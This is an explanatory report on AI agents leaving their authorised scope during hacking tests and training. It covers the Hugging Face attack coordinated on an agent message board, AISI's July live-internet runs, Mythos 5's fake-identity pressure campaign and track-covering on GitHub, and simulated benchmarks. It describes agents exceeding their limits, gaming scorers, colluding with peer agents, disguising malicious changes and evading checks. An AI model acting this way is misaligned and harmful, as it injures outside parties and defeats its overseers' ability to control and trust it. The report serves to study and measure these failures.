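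The order of events favours the investigators' account. Well before the attack, the agents on the board could work out the correct flag for any task. Many were confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no honest solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way to make it look as if they had earned the flag.

Still, the two motives are hard to separate. Since 97 of the 100 agents had the first tag and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both. A private transcript of a successful attempt would have served both purposes, by supplying a working solution and showing what a scorer had accepted. The agents downloaded private benchmark data, and the investigators call the boundary between the two motives ambiguous.

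If agents want answers, developers can reduce the temptation to attack by keeping answers out of reach. But if agents want to know how the scoring works, any organisation that might hold a clue becomes a potential target, even one with no answers. If the agents in this case had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, they would have cheated without being caught and would probably have had little reason to attack anyone.

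### How they justified joining

The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found that the agents often wrote that they were. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one agent reasoned. The investigators saw no agent in these transcripts conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Of the four faults an agent can show after a signal of harm, this behavior is closest to knowing continuation.

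One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason is relevant to whether Hugging Face had agreed to be attacked. An impossible task is a reason to stop and report a fault. The peers' conduct might carry some weight if they had judged the matter independently, but about 95% of the attackers were copies of the same model, often reading the same messages, so their agreement was closer to one judgement repeated hundreds of times.

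Agents also came to treat the message board as a substitute for the people in charge. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no holds were in force and that nothing on the board forbade using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It did not ask in that passage whether their owner would forbid it. Some agents may have mistaken requests from other agents for legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings. The investigators could not examine this possibility because questions about training were outside their remit.

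Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent that had gained access to an email account proposed on the board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had probably taken part in the attack itself. Another agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines because of what the investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials.

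Agents thus objected to particular steps much more often than to the attack as a whole. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part at all after recognising that another had uploaded malicious datasets, which it called malicious activity. So the board contained the information agents needed to refuse, and the same kind of reasoning that led most of them to join could also lead to refusal.

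A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify and didn't look for another way to report. Some posted warnings on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

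As OpenAI also found, the agents seldom tried to deceive people, though they often tried to get past automatic security checks. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes in Hugging Face's code. This fits the motives in the table, since the agents were trying to pass their test and rarely considered the people who might be watching.

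### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not do replays like Anthropic's, and their findings on motive rest on what the agents wrote. That writing is more credible because the agents discussed cheating openly and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it.

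Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no instance of this. Any bias in the analysis probably makes the attacking agents' behavior look better than it was.

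Missing data is less of a worry than it was at first. OpenAI's initial selection of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a larger set, and the investigators now believe they have a little over 90% of what agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. The public sees less of it, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and the report paraphrases the rest. The investigators also disclose that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

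OpenAI set the period under study, which ended on 13 July. The investigators did not examine an episode on 19 July, when agents running another unreleased OpenAI model used material left by the earlier agents to regain control of the package store. The investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether they had hacked unrelated organisations, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers depend largely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the extent of the intrusion, although OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

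## How widespread is it, and how often does it happen in tests?

At least five developers disclosed rogue or unwanted behaviour by their agents in 2026. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* cites the case of Meta's model Muse Spark and the Hugging Face attack as incidents that exposed weak testing environments and access controls. The problem is evidently not confined to one company's training methods. Such a list is poor evidence about persistence, though, because it can include agents that stop at the first sign of harm as well as agents that carry on for days.

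More is known about an OpenAI model that did almost the same thing as Opus 4.7, which *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's exercises, had told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic weakness, and found and used credentials to operate it.

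OpenAI writes that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its own models in July and had to qualify it after its researchers replayed the runs. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven, because its account doesn't describe any test of what the model would have done with better evidence.

Some of the cases at different developers also share a cause. OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents at other developers from the same testing environment. Because one faulty environment can add several companies to the list, counting companies makes the evidence look more independent than it is.

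The victims include public bodies as well as private companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. But even a long list of cases can't show how often agents behave like this, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

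### Ten runs out of 122 on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a count that includes uneventful runs. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models in July on two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for hacking exercises. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

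AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. It attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and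 AISI has found no resulting harm.

A real person's objection is a strong sign of harm, and in this case the agent responded to it by covering its tracks. AISI still cannot say when, or to what extent, the agent thought its surroundings were real. AISI's later investigation found that Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them.

Sol's two actions were milder. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it meant for software on the range. OpenAI says that the setup did not work and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. A server that probably nobody visited and a campaign of deception against a named person therefore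 have equal weight in the count of 19.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 4% to 15%. They weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. The ten runs may therefore represent only a few separate decisions to leave the range, and the true rate is more uncertain than the interval suggests.

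The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence of a low rate, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as a third. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is better supported, although one productive Mythos 5 run could have raised the count for later runs.

A mistake in the exercise's prompt also contributed. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

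### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and older models

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, moved the July test into simulation because AISI could not responsibly repeat it on the live internet to get better numbers. They tested a newer OpenAI model before its public release, running 100 model-written scenarios five times each. In each scenario, the agent faced a hard hacking task with a specified target, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of each command, so nothing the agent did reached a real system.

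The agent usually began with a summary of its supposed earlier work, which suggested next steps that did not include a supply-chain attack. In a typical severe run, the agent noticed that a component of its target matched a real open-source project, looked up the project's maintainer, wrote malicious code, created a false identity and submitted the code. The researchers treated the creation of the false identity as the point where the agent began to affect people outside the exercise.

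GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which is older still and which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Many runs ended with the agent stuck on a sign-up check or unable to get an email address. The rates might have been higher with a larger budget.

The researchers chose ten of the scenarios because these most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. That choice could have inflated the overall result, but not by much. Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of the 50 runs on these ten scenarios. If the overall figure covers about 500 runs, about 146 of them ended in delivery. Excluding those 50 runs would then leave a rate of at least (146 − 26)/450, or about 27%.

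The standard instructions listed the networks in scope but didn't mention the public internet. When the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", runs with unsanctioned actions on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Most of the measured behaviour therefore depended on the absence of that sentence. The four remaining runs are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Astra often reasoned about scope, and it sometimes attacked after classifying the target as out of scope, because it reasoned that its code was designed to be harmless or that no other route was left.

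The older models never asked for permission, but Astra requested it for a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios. With no human there to answer, the harness replied every time with a stock message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human could have refused, so part of Astra's rate reflects the harness, which is of a kind common in such tests. But Astra sometimes went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated, and in other runs it attacked without asking.

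Souly and colleagues consider their main limitation to be Astra's awareness that it was in a simulation. Astra often commented on whether parts of its environment were real, and it found errors in the simulation. The researchers believe this awareness may have driven some of the attacks. An agent that attacks a maintainer it has correctly identified as fictional harms nobody, and it might have treated a real one differently. The July incident is still a reason not to dismiss the result, because Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated and attacked them.

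A test modelled on past incidents also finds only behaviour that resembles them. A model that never made fake contributions to open-source projects during the test might still harm outsiders in ways the scenarios didn't test. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards detecting failures not seen in earlier models as an urgent and open technical question.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

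How often a model attacks depends heavily on where the test begins. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cut off the transcript of the GitHub attack just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, and replaced it with a compressed summary, as a harness would. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. A model continued the task from the summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated replies.

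Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But after only about four, most of its answers to direct questions described attacking as out of scope and harmful to a real person. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%). An operator would normally put such an order in the prompt, and this one contradicted other parts of the summary, so the 12% does not measure how often Mythos 5 disobeys a clear instruction.

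Järviniemi and colleagues found that five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Three were Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two were OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Some of the others may have doubted that the maintainer existed but still given the cautious answer when asked about harm.

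GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack in this test, where Mythos 5 had already planned it. It never delivered malicious code in the September test, where it would have had to devise the attack itself. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also often attacked when given a nearly complete plan and 50 turns to act on it, though both held back in most of Anthropic's replays of the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package.

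Anthropic's own analysis of the GitHub incident supports the same conclusion. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Mythos 5 therefore stands out much more for how readily it starts such an attack than for its willingness to finish one.

This matters outside the laboratory because agents on long tasks constantly take plans from their own summaries, and sometimes from other agents, as happened on OpenAI's message board and in AISI's July test. A developer who measures only how often a model comes up with an attack itself will miss what it does when it receives a plan for one.

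Models that attacked often did so without explicitly considering harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs that contained an attack, depending on the model. Searching the reasoning for concern about harm would have missed the other attacks, even though the same model could usually describe the harm when asked.

Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, did not attack in any run. The researchers suspect this improvement is partly because the model tends to recognise that it may be in an alignment test, which generally leads it to hold back. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can thus raise or lower the rate measured in a simulation.

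The same researchers tested eight recent models, including Astra, in another 100 simulated scenarios and found that models other than Mythos 5 carried out the same kind of unsanctioned attack. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten affected runs in the July count, which probably overstates how specific the behaviour is to that model.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

*ScopeBench* (2026) focuses on the situation that recurs in these cases, where the agent cannot finish its task without leaving its scope. Its pilot contains 30 web-security jobs, each presented as authorised work for a client who wants a particular weakness confirmed. The flag is always behind a boundary that the scope statement forbids the agent to cross. The agent can therefore retrieve the flag only by breaking the rules, and if it follows them, it must report that it could not confirm the weakness.

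Each job comes in three versions, one without a scope statement and two with differently worded ones. The pilot has three runs for every combination of job, version and model, and its total of 2,160 runs implies eight models. The version without a scope statement lets us tell restraint from inability. If a model retrieves the flag in 60 of 90 runs without a scope statement and in 15 of 90 with one, the statement prevented about three quarters of the violations the model could commit. A model that scores 0 out of 90 both times may be unable to do the job, but it would look obedient if we saw only the runs with a scope statement.

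The same ambiguity affects the September comparison between OpenAI's models. Delivering malicious code takes skill, and Sol is much less skilled at hacking than Astra. In December, AISI reported a test on its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in which Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Some of the difference between 6.3% and 29.2% may therefore reflect Sol's lack of skill rather than a choice not to act.

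More capable models can also have fewer occasions to go out of scope. A model that can beat Zero Energy by attacking its assigned targets has less reason to look for a way around them. More capable models also get stuck on fewer of the tasks that people actually give them, so a rising rate of out-of-scope behavior on tasks designed to block the agent doesn't mean the overall rate is rising.

The December test also shows why evaluators should not rely on a test being configured correctly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the range's network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This was four months after AISI promised additional checks on its tasks. But AISI ran the test without internet access, so the error distorted a measurement but could not expose a third party.

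Other experiments on tasks without a permitted solution, including Lee and colleagues' operations tasks and Anthropic's simulated exercises, found rates of 21% to 82%, well above the 8% in AISI's July test. Agents in those experiments had to either fail or break a rule in every run, whereas most of AISI's 122 runs proceeded as intended. The higher rates measure how agents behave when they have no permitted way to succeed, but not how often they face that situation.

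Agents also break rules in ways that affect nobody outside the test. According to a summary of AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Agents did not necessarily cheat in every run, but evaluators should expect some agents to look for unintended routes in any hacking test, including tests that give them no way to reach a third party.

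### From hacking tests to ordinary work

The 8% from the July test is not an estimate for ordinary use, and AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The tasks told the agents to attack something, which most customers never ask for. AISI had also removed the filters that would have blocked many of the actions, and had given internet access to agents working on a very hard problem. The test had only 122 runs, and some of them influenced one another.

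For an agent to harm a third party in this way, it has to reach a dead end, have access to an outside system, decide to attack it, and get past any safeguards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 200 ordinary runs reaches such a dead end, half of those have internet access, the agent attacks in 8% of the remaining cases, and safeguards stop 90% of attacks. Then 2 runs in 100,000 would harm a third party (0.005 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.1). A business that runs an agent a few hundred times a year would probably never see a case, but a developer whose customers start a million runs a day would have about 20 a day.

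Only the attack rate in that calculation has any basis in AISI's data, and that data comes from agents that were assigned hacking tasks. How often agents hit dead ends in ordinary work matters just as much but is harder to measure, because a customer may never learn that a task was impossible.

Anthropic's search of its own records gives a very different figure, less than one run in a million. After a first scan for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar severity. But the first scan selected transcripts for features as common as a web address, so the total presumably includes a great many in which the agent was never stuck and had nothing to attack. The search also depended on Claude recognising the behaviour. The result is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many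 equally serious break-ins in those records, but poor evidence about what an agent does when it runs out of permitted options.

OpenAI has tested behaviour closer to everyday work, including in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Partly on the basis of these tests, OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This appears to contradict AISI's finding that Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to deliver malicious code to an outsider's project.

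Both findings can be correct. A model may stay within its scope more reliably than its predecessor across thousands of coding tasks, yet go further outside it when stuck on a hacking exercise with no filters and an open internet connection. OpenAI was assessing its own product, while AISI was looking for a particular failure under conditions chosen to bring it out. OpenAI's comparison is more useful to customers who want Astra to fix software bugs, and AISI's to those who plan to give it hacking tasks with internet access.

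## Why do agents continue?

No single cause explains all the known cases. The best-supported explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and they are then given a task they cannot finish by permitted means. Long runs, a belief that the target is simulated, messages from other agents, and instructions that set no limits each help explain only some cases. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that trained the models, and much of it shows only correlation.

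### Training that rewards out-of-bounds routes

In one training task, an OpenAI agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site did not let it set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than the task required, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. Another agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied the library into its answer, and also received a positive reward.

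Training on broken tasks reinforces breaking out especially strongly. Many training algorithms credit each attempt with the difference between its score and the average score for the same task. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task with no permitted solution, and one succeeds by breaking out. The average is 0.01, so the break-out gets a credit of +0.99 and every other attempt gets −0.01, which means the algorithm favours only breaking out. If the task were solvable and 60 other agents had succeeded honestly, the average would be 0.61, and the break-out would get +0.39, the same as each honest success.

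OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to find every broken task in a very large run. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched agents' reasoning from past training runs for signs of what they had learned. In one run that contributed to the internal research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their bounds increasingly often over the part of training that OpenAI charted. Cheating overall also rose, though most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website.

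Reinforcement would produce a rise like this, but so could other changes during training. As a model becomes more skilled, it may find more ways out without being more inclined to look for them. The mix of tasks may also change. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model from the same starting point and reward probing in only one of them.

Anthropic has run an experiment close to this. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The task could not be solved honestly, the instructions ruled out unrelated flaws, and notes from other agents explained how to carry out the attack. Anthropic made the necessary exploits easy to test willingness rather than skill. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models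 never did.

Training on reward hacking can therefore produce this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much of it ordinary training produces, because Anthropic deliberately encouraged reward hacking in the variant, whereas developers normally try to remove rewards for it. Anthropic also cites its earlier study *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, which found that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks can generalise to serious misalignment.

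Reinforcement learning does not always push models in this direction. During Mythos 5's training, the share of attempts with mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late. Anthropic also tested its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Opus 5's average score, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, improved from about 4.4 to 1.7 during training. The two companies measured different behaviours and trained on different tasks, so these trends don't contradict OpenAI's. They suggest that the effect of training depends on what the tasks reward.

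A comparison between two versions of Mythos 5 supports this. Anthropic continued training twice from the same midpoint, once with a broader set of tasks that teach limits and once without. The version with those tasks averaged 2.8 on the biased-reasoning test, and the released version averaged 4.1. But Anthropic found no single root cause in training for what Mythos 5 did, and it does not know how closely the mild bias it sees in training relates to the severe bias in the package incident.

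### Tasks with no permitted solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

If agents discussed *D* tasks, 0.93*D* were among the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*D* were among the 700 that some model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Only 198 unsolved tasks exist, so *D* was at most about 213, and agents discussed at most about 15 of the solved tasks.

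"Unsolved" is only a rough stand-in for "impossible". The benchmark makers' estimate implies that about 270 to 360 tasks are impossible. That estimate may be too high, or agents may have got the flag in some impossible tasks by an unintended route. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so it would have counted those tasks among the 700 solved.

ExploitGym also tends to lead stuck agents towards the package store. As Wijk and colleagues point out, its targets are existing software packages, so a stuck agent often thinks of downloading a different version or looking for instructions online. In training two months earlier, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get online by attacking the package store, and failed.

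The factor of 47 probably overstates the effect of impossibility itself, because agents also reason for longer on hard tasks. An agent that solves its task submits its answer and stops, while an agent with an impossible task keeps working. If every agent had the same small chance of finding the board in each hour of work, one that worked for 72 hours would be about 36 times as likely to find it as one that finished in two. Unsolved tasks could therefore dominate the board even if the agents working on them were no more inclined to cheat in any given hour.

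Experiments on blocked agents give better evidence of cause and effect. The test model looked elsewhere only after its target had disappeared. Anthropic also gave its models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations. Nobody had asked these models to attack anything, but they could not complete the tasks without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
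|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

Being blocked can therefore lead an agent to exceed its limits in ordinary technical work, but a model can also stay within its limits every time it is blocked. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason models differ in this way. It has not confirmed this, and the models differ in many other ways.

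An impossible task isn't necessary either, as some of the agents in AISI's July test showed.

### Longer runs

OpenAI found that the longer it allowed agents to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board. Some of these agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. A long run gives an agent more chances to leave the permitted route. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of leaving that route, about 10% of agents would have left it at least once after 100 actions, and about 83% after 1,800. Opus 4.7 had taken roughly 1,800 actions against its assigned target when it turned to the real company.

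Instructions also have less effect as a run goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but only in 55% after one more turn of its own activity. Most of the reminder's decline in effect happened in that turn. An agent may therefore become more likely to exceed its limits with each action, rather than having the same small chance of doing so every time.

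OpenAI's finding on longer runs is hard to interpret as cause and effect because how much reasoning an agent uses depends partly on how hard its task is. The budget OpenAI sets in advance is a better guide, but a larger budget also keeps an agent running into later days, when the board is busier and easier to find. Lee and colleagues better isolate the effect of persistence by comparing agents with and without it on the same tasks.

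Some agents go wrong early in a run. By its 67th action, Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package, with more than 1,800 actions still to come. The length of the run cannot explain why it chose that plan, though it did give the agent time to carry it out.

### Belief in a simulation

Test ranges imitate real systems, so any one realistic detail is only weak evidence that the target is real. Suppose an agent starts with a 5% estimate that its target is real, then finds a detail that 90% of real systems and 60% of simulated ones would have. Its estimate should rise only to about 7%. But ten independent details of the same strength should raise it to about 75%. An agent that explains away each detail separately will still be at 5% after all ten. Mythos 5 reasoned in much this way.

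Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. It found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the websites or applications were fake. Most of these attempts came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. In one case, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

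The model was right about the simulation in those cases, so its mistake was about what a simulation permits. But this training habit is a weak explanation of the package incident. In the affected group of tasks, the habit's rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. Opus 5 finished training with a higher rate, 0.21%, but took severely harmful actions much less often in Anthropic's simulated exercises.

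If a belief drives an action, changing the evidence for the belief should change the action. But in replays, neither signs that the network was real nor signs that it was fake significantly changed what Mythos 5 did. Five times during the original run, the model responded to signs that the network was real by noting that its next step would work either way. It wasn't considering a harmful step on any of these occasions, but they suggest that it often treated whether the network was real as unimportant.

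The test model's belief had more influence on what it did. In replays, replacing the real company's name with a fictional one cut how often the model stopped from 5.5% to zero. Even so, it stopped reliably only when researchers wrote the right conclusion into its reasoning. When they put a neutral sentence in the same place, it stopped 14% of the time.

A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation can't explain why the early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or the agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead, since they all gave other reasons.

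### Other agents

Other agents can supply a plan, assign tasks and make a forbidden action look normal. This may be why participation in the Hugging Face attack spread so quickly across the message board.

OpenAI traces this cooperation partly to training. It trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and thinks they extended the habit to channels it had not provided. Some agents in training left notes in shared infrastructure as memory. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started to collaborate. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

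Agents may also act alike without influencing one another, because hundreds of copies of one model stuck on similar tasks would often choose the same next step. Most agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a typical sample of OpenAI's agents. Among the attackers whose motives the investigators tagged, an interest in the scorer was far more common than assignments from other agents or a wish to help peers.

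Messages from other agents are neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to continue. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, all eight production models could find other agents' notes on how to carry it out, and none attacked. In each of the Claude runs in the four incidents, the agent worked alone.

Experiments provide stronger evidence for the effect of a ready-made plan, such as the one GPT-5.5 took over from Mythos 5, than for the effect of social pressure.

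### Instructions that name a goal and no limits

An agent given a goal but no limits has to infer the limits from context. Stating the limits sharply reduced out-of-scope actions by Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays and by GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations.

OpenAI found an even larger effect in preliminary experiments that measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. With the harness and standing instructions of Codex, the rate could be less than 1% of the rate with the lighter, more generic instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The harness changed along with the instructions, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the wording.

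A lack of stated limits does little to explain the attack on Hugging Face, because ExploitGym restricted agents to exploiting the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents discussed this restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Mythos 5 also did severe harm in most of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, even though the exercises stated a scope.

### Mistaken, reward-seeking or indifferent?

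The causes above are compatible with three broad accounts of what an agent is doing when it attacks an outsider. These accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when the agent learns that its target is real.

| Account | Why the agent attacks | What it does on learning that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken but obedient | It tries to follow its instructions but misjudges what is real or permitted | Stops, unless it believes it has permission |
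| Reward-seeking | It does whatever it expects to raise its score | Stops only if the attack no longer seems to help its score |
| Indifferent to third parties | It gives little or no weight to harm outside its task | Continues unless something else gets in the way |

The accounts can overlap, and they fit some models better than others. Opus 4.7 comes closest to being mistaken but obedient. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected if the model thought it had permission, while a clear prohibition stopped it. A model that obeyed its operator but didn't care about outsiders would also have followed the operator's note. However, a banner on the company's site also had a large effect, so Opus 4.7 did not respond only to its operator. It still rarely considered, unprompted, whether the company had agreed to the attack.

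The evidence on Mythos 5 is mixed. It gave up its original route to publishing the package when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live, which counts against complete indifference. But in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, Mythos 5 continued its attack no matter how much information it had that the maintainer was real.

The two experiments differ in ways that might explain this. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read, before the model had committed to the package. In the other experiment, the information was in a summary of an attack already well under way. Recent text strongly affects Mythos 5, so the same fact might stop it in one position but not in the other.

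Even when a model stops, the reason can be unclear. The line about the live host also implied that the registry was not part of the exercise. A package published there might never reach the fictional company, so a reward-seeking agent would also have reason to drop the plan. Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a simulated route instead, which is consistent with both avoiding harm and pursuing the flag.

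The test model's replays leave the same ambiguity. When researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never tried to attack the real targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated instead of abandoning the task. Anthropic concludes that, with a strong drive to finish and no way to abort, the model would be prone to mistaking another real system for a simulated one.

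Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task, so the first account does not fit them. Reward-seeking explains much of what they did, including their interest in the scorer. It also fits what they chose to hide. They worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning.

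But a purely selfish pursuit of reward does not explain everything on the board. Some agents near the end of their runs arranged for information about the scorer to reach the other agents after their own submissions. This put their own scores at risk, and they would never see the result. One agent that had developed the idea eventually withdrew because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Habits from collaborative training might explain why the others still helped.

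Complete indifference does not explain their behavior either, since some agents refused particular steps on ethical grounds. The attackers seem to have given outsiders' interests some weight, but usually less than they gave to a possible gain for their tasks or for the board. An agent that gives outsiders some weight can still cause serious harm if it puts enough weight on its score.

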